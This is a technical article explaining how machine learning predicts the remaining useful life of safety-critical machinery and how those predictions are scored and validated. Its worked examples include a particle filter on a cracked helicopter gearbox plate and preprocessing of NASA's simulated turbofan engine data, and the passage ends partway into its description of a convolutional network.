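# Machine learning for predicting the remaining useful life of safety-critical machinery, and how the predictions are validated

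## What a remaining useful life prediction is and how it is scored

Remaining useful life (RUL) is the time, or the number of operating cycles, left before a component can no longer do its job. Engineers predict it for parts that wear, crack or corrode, such as bearings, gears, turbine blades and motor windings, using sensor data and sometimes a physical model of the damage. This is called prognostics, and its main use is timing maintenance. Waiting until a part breaks can lead to an accident, while replacing parts on a fixed schedule scraps many that would have run much longer. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (Jamshidi, Kim and Arif, 2025) puts maintenance at 15 to 60 percent of the cost of goods produced, depending on the industry, so better timing is worth a lot of money. On a helicopter or in a nuclear plant, prediction errors matter more than the savings, because a part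 that fails before its predicted date can kill people.

A useful life needs an end point. Engineers set one with a failure threshold, the damage level at which the component counts as failed. If D(t) is the damage at time t and F is the threshold, then

RUL(t) = the smallest s ≥ 0 for which D(t + s) ≥ F

which is the time until the damage first reaches the threshold. Suppose a crack is 6 mm long, grows by 0.1 mm per flight and has a threshold of 10 mm. The part has 40 flights left. If the engineers lower the threshold to 8 mm, the same crack has 20 flights left. If they keep the threshold at 10 mm and the aircraft starts to carry loads that double the growth rate, the answer is again 20.

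A remaining useful life prediction depends on the state of the part, the failure threshold, and how people will use the machine. *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance* (Saxena, Celaya and colleagues, 2010) places the threshold where the risk of complete failure exceeds what the operator will tolerate, which is normally well before the part breaks. A tutorial by NASA Ames Research Center (2010) defines a prediction as conditional on future load and environment. If nobody knows the future load, the prediction rests on an unstated assumption that present conditions will continue.

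Predicting RUL is a different task from finding a fault. In the book chapter *Prognostics*, Goebel, Vachtsevanos and Orchard distinguish a fault, which is an out-of-specification condition that may get worse, from a failure, which is complete loss of function. Detection establishes that something has gone wrong, and diagnosis establishes which part is damaged and what kind of damage it has. Prediction usually starts from a diagnosed fault, so a wrong diagnosis ruins the forecast, because a cracked gear and a worn bearing get worse in different ways. Some methods skip detection and estimate life from hours and loads alone, even when the part has no fault. Others give the probability that the machine will fail within a stated window, such as the next 50 flights, instead of a failure date. Jamshidi and colleagues found only a few studies that predict this probability, although it is close to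 what a maintenance planner has to decide.

### From a sensor signal to a failure date

Engineers can't see the insulation inside a running motor, so they infer its condition from what they can measure. Goebel and colleagues work through one example in full, the motor of an electromechanical actuator, which aircraft increasingly use alongside hydraulic actuators. The fault is a short circuit between neighbouring turns of wire in one winding, where only a thin insulating film separates them.

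Sensors record the motor's voltages and currents. Software filters these signals around two frequencies and averages the strength of the filtered signals over the motor's three phases, which gives four numbers. Values like these, computed from sensor data to track damage, are called health indicators. The engineers put faults of known size into a motor and fitted a neural network to estimate fault size from the four numbers. A damage model then predicts how the fault will grow as current heats the winding and the insulation degrades faster at higher temperatures. The model starts from many slightly different estimates of the present fault size and runs each one forward until it reaches a hazard zone, a range of fault sizes in which failure is likely. The arrival times form the predicted distribution of the failure date, and subtracting the present time gives the RUL. Goebel and colleagues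 ran the scheme on a scaled bench rig with two motors coupled back to back, one as the actuator and one as its load. They describe this as a proof of concept, and they did not measure how often the predicted dates are correct.

A health indicator can also mislead. Ferreira and de Sousa explain in *Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Bearings* that a new crack in a bearing raises the vibration, but continued rolling may smooth the crack's edges and lower the vibration for a while. The bearing would then seem to be recovering to anyone looking only at the vibration level. The vibration climbs again as the damage spreads.

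Most of the forecasts in the cases that follow use one of four kinds of method. Neural networks learn from examples to turn sensor readings into a fault size, a future reading or a remaining life. Particle filters track a hidden state, such as crack length, using many weighted guesses, and increase the weight of those that best fit each new measurement. Relevance vector machines are a Bayesian form of regression that keeps only a few of the training examples and gives a variance with every prediction. Hybrid models combine a physical model of the damage with one learned from data.

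### Records that end in failure and records that stop early

All these methods need examples, and the most useful are run-to-failure records, which contain sensor data covering a component's life until it fails. A censored record stops before failure, usually because someone replaced the part. If a gearbox leaves service in working order after 4,000 hours, we know only that it would have lasted longer than that.

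Records from safety-critical machines are mostly censored, meaning they end before failure, because good maintenance removes parts before they break. In *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* (2014), Ramasso and Saxena noted that field data often show faults at various stages of growth but seldom follow one to failure. Saxena and colleagues discuss this difficulty as the paradox of prognostics, in which ignoring a warning risks the failure and acting on it "eliminates all chances of validating the correctness of the prediction itself". A mechanic who pulls a bearing with 50 predicted hours left can strip it down and measure the damage, but cannot know whether it would have run for 50 hours or 500.

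In the standard statistical method for fitting a lifetime distribution to censored records, a component that failed at age t contributes the probability density of failing at t to the likelihood, and a component removed at age t before failing contributes the probability of surviving beyond t. This works if the removal had nothing to do with the part's hidden condition. But mechanics often remove the parts that look worst. Treating those parts as ordinary survivors overestimates how long parts last, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

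Discarding the censored records distorts the results in the opposite direction. In *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, Hakyemez and Gökhan (2026) kept 2,444 disk drives from working data centres that failed during three quarters of 2024, left out every drive that survived, and capped the life to be predicted at 60 days. Their results therefore apply to drives that will fail soon, which an operator cannot identify in advance.

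Researchers who want complete records have to produce them, either on a test rig or by simulation. Running parts to failure on a rig is slow and expensive, and Saxena and colleagues add that taking the rig apart to measure the damage can change when the part fails. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, NASA's engineers imposed an exponentially growing loss of flow and efficiency on a computer model of a jet engine. Simulation can produce as many complete records as researchers need, but these records all follow a damage law that the engineers chose.

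### Average error and the NASA score

There is less agreement on scoring than one might expect. Saxena, Sankararaman and Goebel, in *Performance Evaluation for Fleet-based and Unit-based Prognostic Methods*, saw a lack of consensus even on what counts as good performance. Most measures start from the error on one machine,

d = predicted life − actual life

A negative d is an early prediction. A positive d is a late prediction, one that gives the component more life than it has, and this is the dangerous error. The usual summary over N machines is the root mean square error (RMSE), in the same unit as the life itself:

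RMSE = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N]

Squaring removes the sign, so RMSE treats early and late errors alike. For its 2008 competition, described in NASA's *Prognostics Data Challenge*, NASA wanted a measure that did not. Entrants received records that stopped some time before failure and had to give the number of cycles left. The NASA score adds up a penalty for each machine:

penalty = exp(−d/13) − 1 if d < 0

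penalty = exp(d/10) − 1 if d ≥ 0

A perfect set of predictions scores zero, and lower scores are better. A prediction 30 cycles early adds about 9 to the total, one 30 cycles late adds about 19, and one 60 cycles late adds about 402. Small errors add similar amounts in either direction, with 0.47 for a prediction 5 cycles early and 0.65 for one 5 cycles late.

As an example, two predictors are each tested on four machines. Predictor A is 30 cycles early on all four, while predictor B is exactly right on three and 60 cycles late on the fourth. Both have an RMSE of 30 cycles. An operator who relies on predictor A wastes 30 cycles of life on every machine, but one who relies on predictor B will run the fourth machine until it fails. The NASA score is 36 for predictor A and 402 for predictor B.

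Two more invented predictors with the same RMSE show that the score is not a measure of safety either.

| Predictor | Errors on four machines (cycles) | RMSE | NASA score | Late predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30, −30, −30, −30 | 30 | 36 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, +60 | 30 | 402 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, −60 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| D | +30, +30, +30, +30 | 30 | 76 | 4 |

Predictor D is late on every machine but still scores better than predictor C, which is never late. Because the score grows exponentially with the error, a single large error outweighs several moderate ones, whether those are early or late. *A Novel Preprocessing-Driven Approach to Remaining Useful Life (RUL) Prediction* (2026) reports RMSE alongside the score because of this sensitivity to outliers.

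The same thing happened with real entries in the 2008 competition. In the tables that Ramasso and Saxena compiled, the entries ranked fifth and eighth on the test engines had almost the same mean squared error, 331.30 and 330.02 (an RMSE of about 18 cycles each), but their scores were 1,219 and 1,646.

Scores from different papers need to be compared with care because the papers don't all define the score the same way. *FedCMAPSS* (2026), a benchmark for training on engine data without pooling it, gives the formula above and sums the penalties. The total grows with the number of machines, so *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) divides it by that number. *A Novel Preprocessing-Driven Approach to Remaining Useful Life (RUL) Prediction* prints the formula without the "− 1", which would give a perfect prediction a penalty of 1 instead of 0. Hakyemez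 and Gökhan define d as predicted minus actual but label negative values late, when they are early.

A more serious limitation is that the penalty depends only on the size and sign of d, not on how much life the engine has left. A prediction that is 30 cycles late scores 19 both on an engine with 200 cycles left, where later predictions can correct the mistake, and on an engine with 5 left, where the mistake ends in a failure.

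### Intervals, coverage and calibration

A single number also doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. If a method predicts a distribution of possible lives and only the median is reported, the actual life will be shorter than the median half the time, even when the distribution is exactly right. A cautious operator would act much earlier, for example at the time by which the predicted chance of failure is 5 percent, and that requires trustworthy probabilities.

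The basic check uses a prediction interval, a range from L to U that is meant to contain the true remaining life with a stated probability. Over N test machines,

coverage = (number of machines whose actual life lies between L and U) / N

mean width = average of (U − L)

Good 90 percent intervals have a coverage close to 0.90, meaning that they contain the actual remaining life of about 90 of every 100 machines. If they contain it for only 70, the method is overconfident. Interval width has to be reported with coverage, because an interval from zero to a million cycles covers every machine but is useless to a planner. The direction of the misses also matters. If the actual life is above the upper bound U, an operator who relied on the interval replaced the part too early. If it is below the lower bound L, the part failed earlier than the method allowed for.

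A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A single prediction interval tests this at only one probability level. In *A procedure for assessing of machine health index data prediction quality*, Kuzio, Zimroz and Wyłomańska (2025) test forecasts of health indicators at levels from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. For each level, they construct an interval meant to contain that percentage of the values and measure the percentage it actually contains. They then average the squared differences between the intended and actual percentages.

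Checking intervals by counting how many contain the true remaining life requires many machines. Suppose a method's 90 percent intervals contain the true value only 70 percent of the time. In a test on ten machines, there is still about a 15 percent chance that at least nine of the intervals will contain it. Data sets with about ten failures are common in this field, and on them a badly overconfident method can pass by chance.

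### Scoring a prediction that keeps changing

In service, the method updates its prediction as new data arrive, and the prediction should improve as failure approaches. Averaging the errors over all the updates mixes early predictions, based on little data, with late ones on which lives may depend. Saxena and colleagues proposed measures that track the predictions for one component over time.

The prognostic horizon is the amount of warning that a method gives:

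prognostic horizon = time of failure − time of the first acceptable prediction

A prediction is acceptable if at least a chosen share β of its probability lies within a fixed band around the actual remaining life. The band's half-width is a fraction α of the component's total life. The prognostic horizon is the time between a method's first acceptable prediction and the failure. For example, if a part fails at flight 300 and α = 0.05, the band extends 15 flights either side of the actual remaining life. If the first acceptable prediction comes at flight 240, the horizon is 60 flights, which is enough time to get a spare that takes 20 flights to arrive but not one that takes 80. Because only the first acceptable prediction counts, a method keeps its horizon even if its later predictions drift out of the band.

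The alpha-lambda test is stricter. It picks a moment a fraction λ of the way from the first prediction to failure, and asks for the prediction to lie within a fraction α of the life actually left at that moment:

(1 − α) × actual life ≤ predicted life ≤ (1 + α) × actual life

Again, at least a share β of the predicted probability must fall between the limits for the prediction to pass. For the same part with α = 0.2, the halfway point is flight 200, when 100 flights remain and the limits are 80 and 120. At flight 280, 20 flights remain and the limits have narrowed to 16 and 24. A prediction of 34 at that point is still inside the 15-flight band of the prognostic horizon, but it fails the alpha-lambda test because it overstates the remaining life by 70 percent.

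Both measures require the true failure date, so researchers can compute them only after the failure, from run-to-failure records. Few have done so. Ramasso and Saxena, in *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, reviewed forty publications that used NASA's simulated engines. Ten reported the NASA score, and two reported the prognostic horizon or the alpha-lambda test. Part of the reason is that the competition asked for only one prediction per engine, whereas both measures follow predictions over time.

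### Three questions for a validation

Validating a predictor means checking whether its average error is small, whether its stated probabilities are right, and whether these results hold on machines unlike those in the test. A predictor can pass one of these checks and fail the others. A method with an RMSE of 10 cycles whose 90 percent intervals extend only 5 cycles either side of the prediction is accurate but badly calibrated. A table of past lifetimes for a type of part can be perfectly calibrated, since one part in ten does fail before the 10 percent mark, but it gives no information specific to the part on a particular aircraft.

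The hardest question is how well a model will work on machines unlike those it was trained on, because a test set usually comes from the same source as the training data. Data leakage, in which information from the test reaches the model during training, can make the measured error too low even for similar machines. NASA's competition gives some idea of how much accuracy can drop. Its organisers held back a final set of 435 engines, which came from the same simulator as the ordinary test engines, and deliberately changed the statistics of the remaining lives. They did this partly to catch entries that had overfitted and partly to catch those that capped their predictions to avoid penalties for late ones. In Ramasso and Saxena's benchmarking paper, the lowest RMSE among the ten best-scoring entries was about 12 cycles on the ordinary test engines and about 23 on the final set.

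Real machines differ more than that. Hakyemez and Gökhan trained the same five types of model on simulated engines and on real disk drives and measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average life. They got about 0.89 on the engines and at best 0.34 on the drives. The comparison does not isolate a cause, because the machines are different and the drive data are noisier and mix many kinds of failure, but it is a reason not to treat simulated results as a forecast of field performance. Test rigs have a similar problem. In the most popular bearing dataset, conditions are so harsh that the bearings last between 38 minutes and just under eight hours. Ferreira and de Sousa found one public bearing record from a machine in real service, a wind turbine, which covers 50 days and contains a single failure.

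## A cracked helicopter gearbox plate and the particle filter

In the main gearbox of a UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter, five planet gears ride on a rotating plate, the planetary carrier, which passes the engines' power to the rotor. Mechanics found a crack in one of these plates during regular maintenance. A plate that breaks in flight can destroy the aircraft, and only a detailed, expensive inspection of the part was certain to find such a crack. Orchard and Vachtsevanos (2007), in *A Particle Filtering Approach for On-Line Failure Prognosis*, tried to forecast the crack's growth from the gearbox's vibration instead.

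*Machine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (Chen, Vachtsevanos and Orchard, 2010) uses data from a test in which engineers started the crack on purpose. They grew it to 1.34 inches and then ran the gearbox through ground-air-ground cycles, which imitate the loads of a flight. In each cycle the load rose from 20 percent to 120 percent and fell again, at about 25 cycles an hour. Strain gauges on the plate measured the crack's length at a few points in the test. The crack reached the edge of the plate in cycle 714, at a length of 6.21 inches, and the paper treats this as the moment of failure.

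The forecasts were blind because the researchers received the measured lengths one at a time, up to cycle 650, and had to predict the next length before seeing it.

### Paris' law and the number nobody can measure

Engineers usually describe the growth of a fatigue crack with Paris' law, an empirical formula:

dL/dn = C × (U × ΔK)^m

Here L is the crack length and n is the number of load cycles. ΔK is the change in stress intensity at the crack's tip during one cycle, so it grows with the load and usually with the length of the crack. C and m are constants of the material. For many metals m is about 3, so doubling ΔK makes the crack grow about eight times as fast.

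U corrects for crack closure. The two faces of a crack touch before the load reaches its minimum, so only part of each load swing pulls the tip open. Orchard and Vachtsevanos could calculate ΔK with a finite element model, which divides the plate into small pieces and computes the stress in each, but they could not measure U. Even for a well-studied titanium alloy, engineers have only upper and lower limits for U. Running Paris' law with both limits gives an earliest and a latest failure date, but no probabilities for the dates between them. The researchers considered this good enough for scheduling regular maintenance but too crude for decisions during a flight.

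They therefore replaced U with an unknown number α, which starts at 1 and may drift, and estimated it from the data as the crack grew:

L(t+1) = L(t) + C × α(t) × [ΔK₁(t)^m + ΔK₂(t)^m] + noise

α(t+1) = α(t) + noise

feature(t) = h(L(t)) + noise

ΔK₁ and ΔK₂ belong to the two ends of the crack. The feature is a health indicator that compares the main peak in the gearbox's vibration spectrum with the smaller peaks on either side of it. The function h gives the feature value that a crack of a given length should produce.

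### The particle filter step by step

Here, each particle in the filter is a guess at the values of L and α, and its weight is its share of the total probability.

1. The computer draws the starting particles around the known initial crack length and gives them equal weights.
2. It moves every particle forward by one cycle with the growth equation, using the load of that cycle and adding a small random change to both L and α.
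3. When a vibration reading arrives, it works out for each particle how probable that reading would be if the particle's length were the true one. It multiplies the particle's weight by this probability and then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. After several readings, a few particles hold nearly all the weight and the rest are useless. The computer checks for this with the effective number of particles, 1/(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²). If this falls below a set limit, it resamples, drawing a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to the weights and making the weights equal again.
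5. To forecast, it runs every particle forward to the failure threshold along the expected loads, now without readings, as in the earlier motor example. Each arrival time counts with its particle's weight.

This example shows one update with four invented particles. For simplicity, each particle has a constant crack growth rate with no random change, and the failure threshold is 4 inches. After 50 cycles, the crack length estimated from the vibration reading is 2.80 inches, with a standard error of 0.08 inch.

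| Particle | Length at start (inches) | Growth per cycle (inches) | Length after 50 cycles | Weight before reading | Weight after reading | Cycles left to 4 inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.40 | 0.002 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 750 |
| B | 2.50 | 0.004 | 2.70 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 325 |
| C | 2.50 | 0.006 | 2.80 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 200 |
| D | 2.60 | 0.008 | 3.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 125 |

Particle C matches the reading exactly. Particle B is 1.25 standard errors away, so the reading is 0.46 times as probable for B as for C. This factor is 0.04 for D and 0.001 for A. Dividing each factor by the sum of the factors gives the new weights.

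The average length moves from 2.75 to 2.78 inches, and the average growth rate rises from 0.0050 to 0.0054 inch per cycle. No sensor measures the growth rate. Its estimate changes because the particles that best match the measured length also tend to have higher growth rates. The filter learns α in the same way.

The effective number of particles is now 1.9 out of 4. If the computer resamples when this number falls below half the particles, it would do so now, and a likely result is one copy of B and three of C. The random changes in the next cycle would then make the copies differ.

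The last column gives the remaining life. The part has a 3 percent chance of failing by 125 cycles and about a 70 percent chance of failing by 200, and it is nearly certain to fail by 325. The average is 236 cycles, but if an operator planned to replace the part then, it would have about a 70 percent chance of failing first.

### Seven forecasts from one plate

For the real plate, the researchers reported the predicted length at seven points with two sets of bounds. Their longer paper, *A particle-filtering approach for on-line fault diagnosis and failure prognosis* (Orchard and Vachtsevanos, 2009), gives the same numbers. All lengths are in inches.

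| Cycle | Measured length | Predicted length | 95% bounds | Three-sigma bounds | Within 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.03 to 2.17 | 0.74 to 2.46 | yes |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 2.09 to 2.71 | 1.93 to 2.87 | yes |
| 230 | 3.02 | 2.90 | 2.79 to 3.01 | 2.73 to 3.07 | no |
| 400 | 3.54 | 3.80 | 3.54 to 4.06 | 3.41 to 4.19 | yes, on the bound |
| 550 | 4.07 | 4.30 | 4.11 to 4.60 | 3.85 to 4.75 | no |
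| 650 | 4.52 | 4.71 | 4.48 to 5.08 | 4.20 to 5.70 | yes |
| 750 | 6.78 | 6.61 | 6.42 to 6.76 | 6.38 to 6.84 | no |

The average error is 0.21 inch, which is good for a crack that grew by more than 5 inches. The growth was also uneven. The crack lengthened by 0.018 inch per cycle at first, slowed to about 0.003 inch per cycle in the middle of the test, and then grew by 2.26 inches in the last hundred cycles of the table. The physical model helped most where the growth rate changed. At cycle 750, a straight line through the two previous measurements would have predicted 4.97 inches, an error of 1.81 inches, while the particle filter's prediction was 0.17 inch short. At cycles 400, 550 and 650, however, the straight line would have been closer than the filter.

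The 95 percent bounds did less well, and the crack length fell outside them in three of the seven forecasts. If the stated probability were right and the forecasts were independent, three or more misses would happen in only about 0.4 percent of such tests. The forecasts are not fully independent, because an error in α or h carries over from one to the next, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies, but it still points to overconfidence. The misses were small, at 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02 inch, but in two of them, at cycles 230 and 750, the crack was longer than the upper bound, which is the dangerous direction.

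All seven measured crack lengths lie within the three-sigma bounds, which should contain 99.7 percent of the values if the errors follow a bell curve, but seven measurements are too few to confirm that coverage. Four of the seven lie within the 95 percent bounds, which is compatible with a true coverage anywhere from about 18 to 90 percent.

We also can't tell from one plate how much plates differ. Another plate might have slightly different material constants, a crack at a different angle, or a gearbox that vibrates differently. The seven points show that the method could follow this crack under these loads, but not how often its bounds would hold across a fleet.

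The forecasting method probably explains some of the overconfidence. In step 5 the researchers moved each particle forward by its average growth and kept its weight fixed, so no new randomness entered after the last reading. They argued that the error this causes is negligible compared with errors in the model, and the shortcut saves a lot of computing. But the forecast for cycle 230, made 130 cycles ahead, had bounds only 0.22 inch apart. The 2009 paper adds a second method, which spreads the particles out again at every future step so that the uncertainty can grow. Orchard and Vachtsevanos tested it on a simulated crack after deliberately giving the filter the wrong kind of noise, and the true failure fell inside the 95 percent interval. They did not use it for the plate's results table.

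*Advances in Uncertainty Representation and Management for Particle Filtering Applied to Prognostics* (Orchard, Kacprzynski and colleagues, 2008) combines the spreading method with a correction loop and applies both to data from a cracked gearbox plate. The loop compares predictions made five steps ahead with the readings. If the error is above 10 percent, the loop multiplies the variance of α's random changes by 1.20 so that the filter can adapt faster, and if the error is below 10 percent, it multiplies the variance by 0.95. The researchers chose these values from simulations, set the five steps arbitrarily, and left automatic tuning to future work.

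### Help that a helicopter in service would not have

Between forecasts, the researchers used each new strain-gauge measurement to correct h, the function that links vibration to crack length, so the next forecast started from a nearly exact length. The longest forecast in the table covers 170 cycles, or about seven hours of running. A helicopter in service has no strain gauges on its carrier plate to provide these corrections. Orchard and Vachtsevanos expected that h would carry over to later use with minor adjustments, but checking this would require a second plate. If h were off by half an inch, the filter's estimate of crack length would be too, and the error could not be detected from vibration readings.

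The engineers also knew from the start that the plate had a crack, and where it was. Finding a crack in service is a separate problem, for which Blunt and Keller (2006), in *Detection of a fatigue crack in a UH-60A planet gear carrier*, developed two vibration methods. They tried them on data from cracked and sound gearboxes, both in a test cell and on aircraft. The 2009 paper also includes a detection run, but the crack was already 3.4 inches long and the filter had to detect when it began to grow quickly. It raised the alarm 35 cycles after the rapid growth started, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and about a 31 percent chance of missing the change.

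The table also shows errors in crack length, but a maintenance planner needs to know the remaining life. The same error in length means a larger error in life when the crack is growing slowly. When it grows by 0.003 inch per cycle, an error of 0.26 inch amounts to roughly 85 cycles. Near the end, when it grows by more than 0.02 inch per cycle, an error of 0.17 inch amounts to about 8 cycles.

The 2009 paper reports one forecast of the failure itself. With 325 cycles expected to remain, the filter predicted failure at cycle 713; the measured failure was at cycle 714. But one accurate forecast for one plate can't show whether the method's distribution of remaining life has the right width.

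### Forecasting without knowing the future load

The known load may be the hardest test condition to reproduce in service. ΔK depends on the load, and Paris' law raises ΔK to the power m, so a moderate change in how pilots fly the aircraft has a large effect on how fast the crack grows.

Around cycle 320 of the test, the engineers lowered the maximum load from 120 to 93 percent, which shrank the load swing from 100 points to 73. With m = 3, a crack of a given length then grows at 0.73³, or 39 percent, of its former speed. A part with 300 cycles left under the heavy loads would have about 770 left under the lighter ones. If an operator thinks the two kinds of flying are equally likely, the forecast should have one peak near 300 cycles and another near 770, because the average, 535, is far from both.

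The filter's estimate of α jumped when the load changed. Orchard and Vachtsevanos present this as an advantage, since engineers can use such a jump to detect a change in operating conditions. The jump also suggests that the load used in the growth equation did not fully account for the load reduction, since α should otherwise have stayed steady. The first forecast of crack length across the change, made at cycle 230 for cycle 400, was 0.26 inch too long. Assuming a continued heavier load would cause an error in this direction, but so could a flaw in the growth model.

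A particle filter can adapt to a change in load only after it has happened. To account for future changes, engineers have to run the particles under many plausible load histories, weighted by how likely each one is, which widens the predicted distribution of remaining life. The quality of the prediction then depends on how well they can forecast the helicopter's future use as well as the crack's growth.

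### Why the researchers favoured the method

Despite these limits, a particle filter has advantages here. It combines the physics of crack growth with data, which it uses to estimate the one number that the physics can't supply. It also produces probabilities, which the upper and lower limits from Paris' law do not. Orchard and Vachtsevanos point out that engineers can change the threshold at any time. From cycle 100, for example, the same particles can give the expected dates when the crack will reach 3.0, 3.5 and 4.5 inches. Thresholds like these could trigger an inspection, then a limit on loads, then a replacement.

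The researchers also compared the particle filter with an extended Kalman filter, which describes the hidden state by an average and a variance and so works best when errors follow a bell curve. They report that the particle filter was always more accurate and more precise, but they give no error figures for the comparison on the plate. The particle filter needs only modest computation, which matters because it was meant to run on board, inside the health and usage monitoring systems that many helicopters carry. The detection run used 500 particles, and Orchard and colleagues found that the particle filter took about as long as the Kalman filter.

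### Later work on gears and motors

The finite element model is the most demanding part of the method, and later researchers tried to do without it. Chen and colleagues used the same plate but replaced Paris' law with a small network of 16 if-then rules, fitted to the vibration feature, that predicts the feature's next value from its last four. A particle filter corrected the predictions as readings came in. At cycle 366, the method predicted that the plate would last 336 more cycles, and it lasted 348. From then until the failure, the forecasts had an average error 23 percent lower than those of the same network without the filter.

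However, Chen and colleagues took both the training and test data from this one plate. They set the failure threshold at 3.46, the value of the vibration feature that corresponds to the crack reaching the plate's edge. Engineers could know that value only from a plate that had already failed, so using it as the threshold is a form of data leakage.

In *An Integrated Approach for Gear Health Prognostics*, He, Bechhoefer and colleagues tested their model on a different gear from the one they fitted it to, which the plate work had not done. They used spiral bevel gears that NASA ran until the teeth pitted, a kind of surface damage that Paris' law does not describe well. They measured the damage by the mass of metal debris in the oil and combined six vibration measures into one health indicator. After fitting the growth model and the link between vibration and debris on one experiment, they ran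 a filter with 1,000 particles on another. The forecasts came very close to the true remaining life only in the last 200 time steps. The threshold of 22 milligrams of debris came from the gear under test, so the forecast was not fully blind.

In *From Winding-Fault Geometry to Reliability*, Widjiantoro, Indriawati and colleagues (2026) applied the particle filter to motor windings, which the previous section covered. They simulated a short circuit spreading through a winding and used the filter to estimate the share of short-circuited turns from the motor's currents and speed. The estimates were accurate, with an RMSE of about 0.3 percent of the turns. The researchers then compared four ways to forecast when the share would reach 12 percent, in a simulation that compressed the whole decline into a few seconds.

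All four methods predicted failure too late. The true remaining life was 2.89 seconds, and the predictions ranged from 3.06 to 3.25 seconds. The simplest method, a straight line through recent estimates, was the closest, while the particle forecast was 3.24 seconds. The damage was accelerating slightly, and all four methods extrapolated from its recent rate. When the researchers added a sudden jump in damage, no method could predict it from the earlier data. They plan to test the scheme on real motors next.

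## Simulated turbofan engines and neural networks

The particle filter for the gearbox plate relied on Paris' law. A jet engine wears in several places at once, and engineers have no comparable equation that turns its sensor readings into remaining life. A neural network can learn the relationship between the two from examples, but it needs many run-to-failure records, which airlines seldom have. In 2008 NASA released a set of simulated records, which became the most widely used test data in the field.

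### How NASA's engines wear out

The records come from C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation), a computer model of a large airliner engine. NASA's *Simulating Degradation Data for Prognostic Algorithm Development* gives the engine's thrust as about 90,000 pounds. The user sets the altitude, speed and throttle, and the model computes temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds throughout the engine.

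As the blades of a fan or compressor wear, less air flows through and the efficiency drops. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, NASA's engineers gave each simulated engine a random amount of initial wear and made these losses grow exponentially at a random rate below a fixed limit. The engine model converted the losses into sensor readings, and the engineers added noise.

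The simulated engine counts as failed when its health index, the smallest of several operating margins, reaches zero. The margins NASA names are the stall margins of the rotating parts, which measure how far they are from a breakdown of the airflow, and the exhaust gas temperature margin. An engine can therefore fail in the simulation without any part breaking.

When damage grows exponentially, most of it appears late. A loss that starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every 25 flights reaches 1.6 percent after 100 flights and 6.4 percent after 150, so half of the damage appears in the last 25 flights.

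NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025) describes the simulated data as a table in which each row gives three operating settings and 21 sensor readings for one flight. The four subsets differ in the number of operating conditions and in where the fault develops.

| Subset | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions | Faults | Length of training records (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
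| FD001 | 100 | 100 | 1 | compressor | 128 to 362 |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | 6 | compressor | 128 to 378 |
| FD003 | 100 | 100 | 1 | compressor, fan | 145 to 525 |
| FD004 | 249 | 248 | 6 | compressor, fan | 128 to 543 |

Every training record runs to failure, while the test records stop some time before it, as in the 2008 competition. The test records range from 19 to 486 cycles. NASA also published the true remaining lives for these four subsets, so anyone can compute the prediction error.

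The simulation leaves out much of what happens to engines in service. Gupta's *Auditing Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS Remaining Useful Life Evaluation* lists maintenance, sensor drift and differences within a fleet among the things the simulation may not capture. The simulated engines are never washed or repaired, and none leaves service before failing, so the training set has no censored records. A later version of the data, N-CMAPSS, uses recorded flight conditions.

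### Turning records into training examples

Researchers usually begin by discarding sensors that carry no information. In FD001, seven of the 21 readings stay almost constant over an engine's life, including the temperature and pressure at the fan inlet, because all flights take place under the same conditions. The remaining 14 include the temperature at the high-pressure compressor outlet and the fan speed.

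These readings have different units, so the next step is normalisation, which puts them on a common scale:

z = (reading − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation should come from the training engines alone, to avoid data leakage.

When engines fly under several operating conditions, normalising all sensor readings with one mean and standard deviation can hide wear. Suppose a healthy engine has a compressor temperature of 1,590 degrees at sea level and 1,350 degrees at high altitude, with a standard deviation of 8 degrees in each condition, and that wear adds 16 degrees. If half the flights belong to each condition, the overall mean is 1,470 and the overall standard deviation is about 120. At sea level, a healthy engine then has z = 1.00 and a worn one has z = 1.13, a small difference compared with the gap between sea level and altitude. With a separate mean and standard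 deviation for each condition, the healthy engine has z = 0 and the worn one has z = 2 in both conditions.

Most networks need inputs of a fixed length, but the records vary in length. Researchers therefore cut each record into sliding windows, usually of 30 cycles, each starting one cycle after the last. A 200-cycle record gives 171 windows. The 20,631 rows of FD001 give 17,731 windows, but these come from only 100 engines.

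Each window needs a label, the remaining life at its last cycle. If T is the cycle of failure and t is the present cycle, the usual label is

label = min(125, T − t)

Researchers cap the remaining-life labels because it is hard to tell from a healthy engine's readings whether it has 140 or 240 cycles left, and a network trained to predict the difference will fit noise. With a cap of 125, an engine that fails at cycle 200 is labeled 125 at cycle 60, instead of 140, and 50 at cycle 150. The practice goes back to the 2008 competition. According to Ramasso and Saxena, the runner-up limited a recurrent network's estimates to 130 cycles, and the winners also capped theirs.

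The cap also affects the test. A network trained with a cap of 125 cycles will predict about 125 for an engine with 180 cycles left. The error is about 55 cycles if the researcher scores this against the true remaining life, but about zero if the test labels are capped too. If one test engine in ten were like this and the network predicted the rest exactly, its RMSE would be about 17 cycles with uncapped test labels and about zero with capped ones.

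### One window through a convolutional network

A convolutional network detects short patterns anywhere in the window. *Remaining Useful Life Estimation for Turbofan Engines* (Galchar, Goel and Kanu, 2026) describes each layer of one such network. For FD001, its input is a grid of readings from 14 sensors over 30 cycles, or 420 numbers.

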